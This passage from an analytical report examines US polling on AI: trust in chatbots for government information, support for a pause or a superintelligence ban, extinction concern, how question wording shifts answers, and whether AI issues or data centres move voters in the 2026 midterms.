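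The figures on using AI for election information come from different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. In 2023, 14% of adults were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the presidential election. In September 2026, according to Labow, 21% had used it or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. The later question covered a midterm election and a narrower use, and it also counted people who had already used AI.

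Repeated poll questions provide better evidence. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults aged 60 or older who used AI in their personal lives rose from 36% in April 2025 to 44% in August and 50% in November. Women's use rose faster than men's over the same period.

AP-NORC also repeated several of its 2024 questions between 29 July and 10 August 2026, with 1,036 adults.

| Answer | 2024 | 2026 |
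|---|---|---|
| Gets information about the government from an AI chatbot at least daily | 6% | 11% |
| Never gets information about the government from an AI chatbot | 69% | 51% |
| Little or no trust in what AI chatbots say about the government | 81% | 71% |
| Thinks AI chatbots' results are rarely or never factual | 51% | 41% |
| Not confident that information from AI is reliable | 64% | 49% |
| More concerned than excited about AI's effect on how they get information | 52% | 47% |

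The margin of error on the change between the two polls is at most about 6 points, and smaller for percentages near zero. The fall in general concern, from 52% to 47%, could be due to chance, but the other changes are probably real, so the two-thirds figure in Swenson and Sanders's 2024 story is out of date. Distrust is still common, with only 9% of respondents very or extremely confident in information from AI in 2026.

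The center's full results do not support its press release's claim that use of AI-powered search results grew from 7% to 15% (AP-NORC, 2026). Those percentages are the shares of people who had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in a source to give accurate information about the election outcome. The source was an AI chatbot in 2024 and AI-powered search results in 2026, so the figures aren't comparable even as measures of trust.

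Sanders co-wrote the AP's story on the 2026 poll, *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders, 2026). The story was about trust in the government and did not report the poll's results on AI.

In the 2026 poll, 52% thought AI would do more to hurt than help society over the next 10 years, up from 44% in a September 2025 poll of 3,154 adults. The share expecting more help than harm fell from 22% to 14%. People's expectations for themselves barely changed, with 26% in both polls expecting AI to do them more harm than help. More Americans now use chatbots and fewer distrust their answers, but they have not become more hopeful about AI. These attitudes are compatible, since a chatbot that gives better answers may also be better at doing someone's job.

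## What the polls show about public support for slowing AI

In April 2023, a summary of YouGov's first poll on a pause appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many people who worry about the dangers of AI discuss the subject. The summary highlighted the 46% who were concerned about extinction and the 69% who supported a pause, and cautioned that the poll's mention of the technology leaders' letter may have influenced the answers. Some readers were surprised that so many people agreed with them. Others replied that people will answer questions about things they know nothing about, and that such answers don't affect how they vote. One reader noted that support for European green parties had not surged, even though over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity.

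Between May and July 2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues put YouGov's extinction-concern and pause questions to 1,099 US adults, as reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). This was one wave of their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which recruits people from several online panels.

Campaigners and politicians have quoted newer polls. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the campaign group Public Citizen, lists an Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% thought people need to keep up with AI's advance. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to act in a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. He wrote that 55% of Americans think AI will do more harm than good, citing a Quinnipiac University poll. That question was about people's day-to-day lives, according to Quinnipiac's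 *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the same respondents were asked about health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good.

All of these people credited the pollster rather than a journalist. It is unclear whether campaigners, officials or companies have used the October 2026 AP-NORC results in the same way, or whether any of them has cited Linley Sanders's stories. Her influence would be hard to trace anyway, because someone who learned of a result from her story would probably call it an AP-NORC poll.

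### A mandate or cheap agreement

Some people think these polls give governments a mandate to slow AI. YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the AIMS survey all found that supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and that poll used a probability panel, so the result doesn't only reflect the views of people who sign up for online surveys. Voters also don't need to understand how companies train AI models to have a legitimate view on how much risk those companies may impose on them.

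Sceptics think the agreement means little because it is easy to give. A pause sounds prudent, pollsters rarely mention its drawbacks, and respondents lose nothing by saying yes. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, the write-up of the Rethink Priorities poll, Elsey and Moss (2023) worry about "pseudo-opinions", answers that don't reflect any meaningful attitude. The AIMS survey gives some grounds for this worry. In it, 72% agreed that AI safety is among the world's most important issues, but 30% also agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is among the most important social issues. Few of that 30% can have thought much about robot welfare before.

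If the public mandate to slow AI is real, support should hold up when pollsters change the wording of the question or clearly state the downsides, and it should affect how some people vote.

### Other wordings

Support for a pause stays fairly steady when the wording changes. In the AIMS survey, 69.1% supported one when the question included the case for it, almost the same as YouGov's first result. When Anthis and colleagues framed the question from the critics' point of view, 65.9% did.

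Elsey and Moss tried harder to balance the question in their poll of 2,444 adults. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of giving the number as more than 1,000, and included the opposing view of "other technology leaders". In their poll, 51% favoured a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with about three-quarters for YouGov's balanced wording. The two samples came from different sources, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But people may well be less keen on a pause when they hear that experts disagree.

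Opinions on extinction depend much more on the question. When the AIMS survey repeated YouGov's extinction-concern question, 51.5% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll. Anthis and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant because they lacked details of YouGov's results. With samples of 1,099 and 20,810, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points before weighting, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Concern may have grown in the weeks between the surveys, or the many other AI questions in the AIMS survey may have raised it.

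A bigger problem is that "concerned" mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Some people may also mean that they feel anxious about it.

Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and worry separately, and both results were much lower than YouGov's 46%. Only 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In daily life, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

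The time limit in a question about extinction seems to matter a lot. In the AIMS survey, 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but the statement gave no time limit, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. When the polling company Public First asked about the next 100 years, 22% of Americans put the chance of a superintelligence causing extinction in that time above 10% (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024, *What does the public think about AI?*).

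Most Americans did not expect AI to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 22% thought it at least moderately likely, which is a lot of people for such an extreme outcome. Even if all of them had supported a pause, they would have made up less than half of the 51% who did. Most supporters must have had other reasons, or thought a small risk was enough.

### "Too fast" and a pause

Several pollsters have asked about the speed of AI without asking about a pause. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The figure was 57% in a presentation by Blue Rose Research, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The polling firm also tests which videos increase support for Democrats.

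| Poll | Date | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 49% |
| Blue Rose Research | Early 2026 | 57% |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | May 2026 | 71% |
| Gold | September 2026 | 50% |
| Labow | September 2026 | 64% |

The two September figures are 14 points apart, so one poll isn't enough to establish how large this group is. Differences in the wording and the answer options may explain part of the gap, as may the difference between voters and all adults. Quinnipiac University's 51% is the share who said AI was moving faster than they had expected, which people pleased with the pace could also say.

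Thinking that AI is developing too fast is also different from supporting a pause. Someone who thinks so might prefer compulsory safety tests, more time for schools to adapt or help for people who lose their jobs. They might also think that a pause would fail because companies abroad would ignore it.

Some people also support slowing AI without saying that it is moving too fast. In the AIMS survey, 49% said the pace was too fast, but 71% supported "government regulation that slows down AI development", a gap of at least 22% of respondents. Some of them were probably among the 19% who weren't sure about the pace and thought it better to be careful. The format may also have raised support, since people tend to agree with statements that a survey presents to them. The 64% in the AP-NORC poll therefore can't be used as a measure of support for a pause, which could be higher or lower.

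### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A September 2026 poll included a question about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced on 3 September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

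The following week Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

The Republican figure is remarkable if respondents knew that two of the most left-wing members of Congress had proposed the bill, but Common Dreams doesn't say whether they knew. It paraphrases the question and names no sponsor of the poll other than Data for Progress. Without the exact wording, readers can't tell whether respondents heard any argument against the bill or anything about its costs.

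The paraphrase shows a weakness in the poll, which combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Someone who strongly favoured the ban but had doubts about the pause had to give one answer for both. The 68% is evidence of support for the package, so it would be a mistake to quote it as support for a pause alone.

### Stated costs

Fewer than half of Americans polled by Public First in 2024 supported slowing AI when told that it could mean losing the lead to China. Public First asked them to choose between the US staying at the technological frontier, developing AI rapidly so that it has the most powerful systems, and the US putting responsible development first, even if that meant moving more slowly and China or another country getting ahead. Dupont and colleagues report that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

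Public First also asked people to explain their choice. One Republican man who chose the frontier said he didn't want China to be ahead in anything. Another, who chose responsible development, thought the US could deal with China better than with "the threat of AI amok". Both had evidently noticed the trade-off, which most questions about a pause don't require people to consider.

The question was not neutral, though. It mentioned a drawback of going slowly but none of going fast, such as accidents or lost jobs. It also treated losing the lead as an acceptable consequence of responsible development, while supporters of a slowdown often hope for an agreement that would bind China too. The poll is also more than two years old. Still, the possibility of China getting ahead is part of the policy debate. Ortutay and Sanders give it as President Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown.

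Newer polls that mention the AI race have found more support for caution. In *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, Stanciuc (October 2026) reported that voters in the two states preferred safety measures to winning the race. TIME reported on another poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. But safety measures and regulation are smaller concessions than accepting second place, and many people probably want both rules and the lead.

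AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, whose support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would last until research proves such systems safe. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

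This is perhaps the best evidence on what people mean when they support a pause. When a question offers only "support" and "oppose", people have to imagine the alternative. If they imagine companies doing whatever they like, a pause looks attractive. When they are offered safety rules without a stop to development, most prefer the rules. The same thing happened with data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

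The AI Policy Institute has an interest in these results. It says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* that it educates people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and it has a sister organisation that campaigns on the issue. The institute's standards option described guardrails that would keep AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons. If respondents assumed these would work, they had little reason to want a ban. People often advocate a pause because they doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails.

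The survey also found that 82% of respondents agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This helps the case for a pause, because the policy would effectively halt the most advanced work if no company could show this. But the statement didn't mention a halt and came with no opposing argument, so it's hard to know how many of the 82% would accept one that lasted for years.

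People's willingness to accept losses also depends on who bears them. Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that 58% would prioritise help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% would prioritise outcompeting the rest of the world. The second option mentioned companies profiting while eliminating American jobs, which probably reduced support for it. Respondents were deciding about other people's profits, so this was an easier choice than one that would affect their own wages or their country's security.

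### Whether AI moves votes

Few Americans seem to choose candidates mainly because of AI. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

Polls before the November 2026 midterm elections gave similar results. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that the economy was the top issue for voters in the Pew Research Center's survey. At Gallup, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

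The AP also polled people who voted in the 2026 midterm elections. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), so at most about 3 in 10 could have named AI. Linley Sanders co-wrote the AP's main story about these voters, *What motivated voters in the 2026 midterm elections* (Sanders, Lodhi and Yoo, 2026).

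Rankings like these somewhat understate AI's influence. Worries about AI and jobs may show up under "the economy", and an issue that ranks low nationally can still decide a close race. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Proceed with Caution* that voters in a July 2026 survey for the think tank Third Way worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Lost jobs and higher bills fit that description better than extinction does.

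Data centres have had a clearer effect on campaigns. In March, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data centre in their community. Given three possible reasons, 72% of these opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include fear of AI itself, so the poll can't show how much that fear contributed to the opposition.

Politicians have responded to this opposition more readily than to support for a pause on AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided taking up Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, while midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to embrace ideas such as a pause on data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Companies need these centres to train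 and run their largest models, so voters' anger about electricity bills could slow AI more than their fear of the technology.
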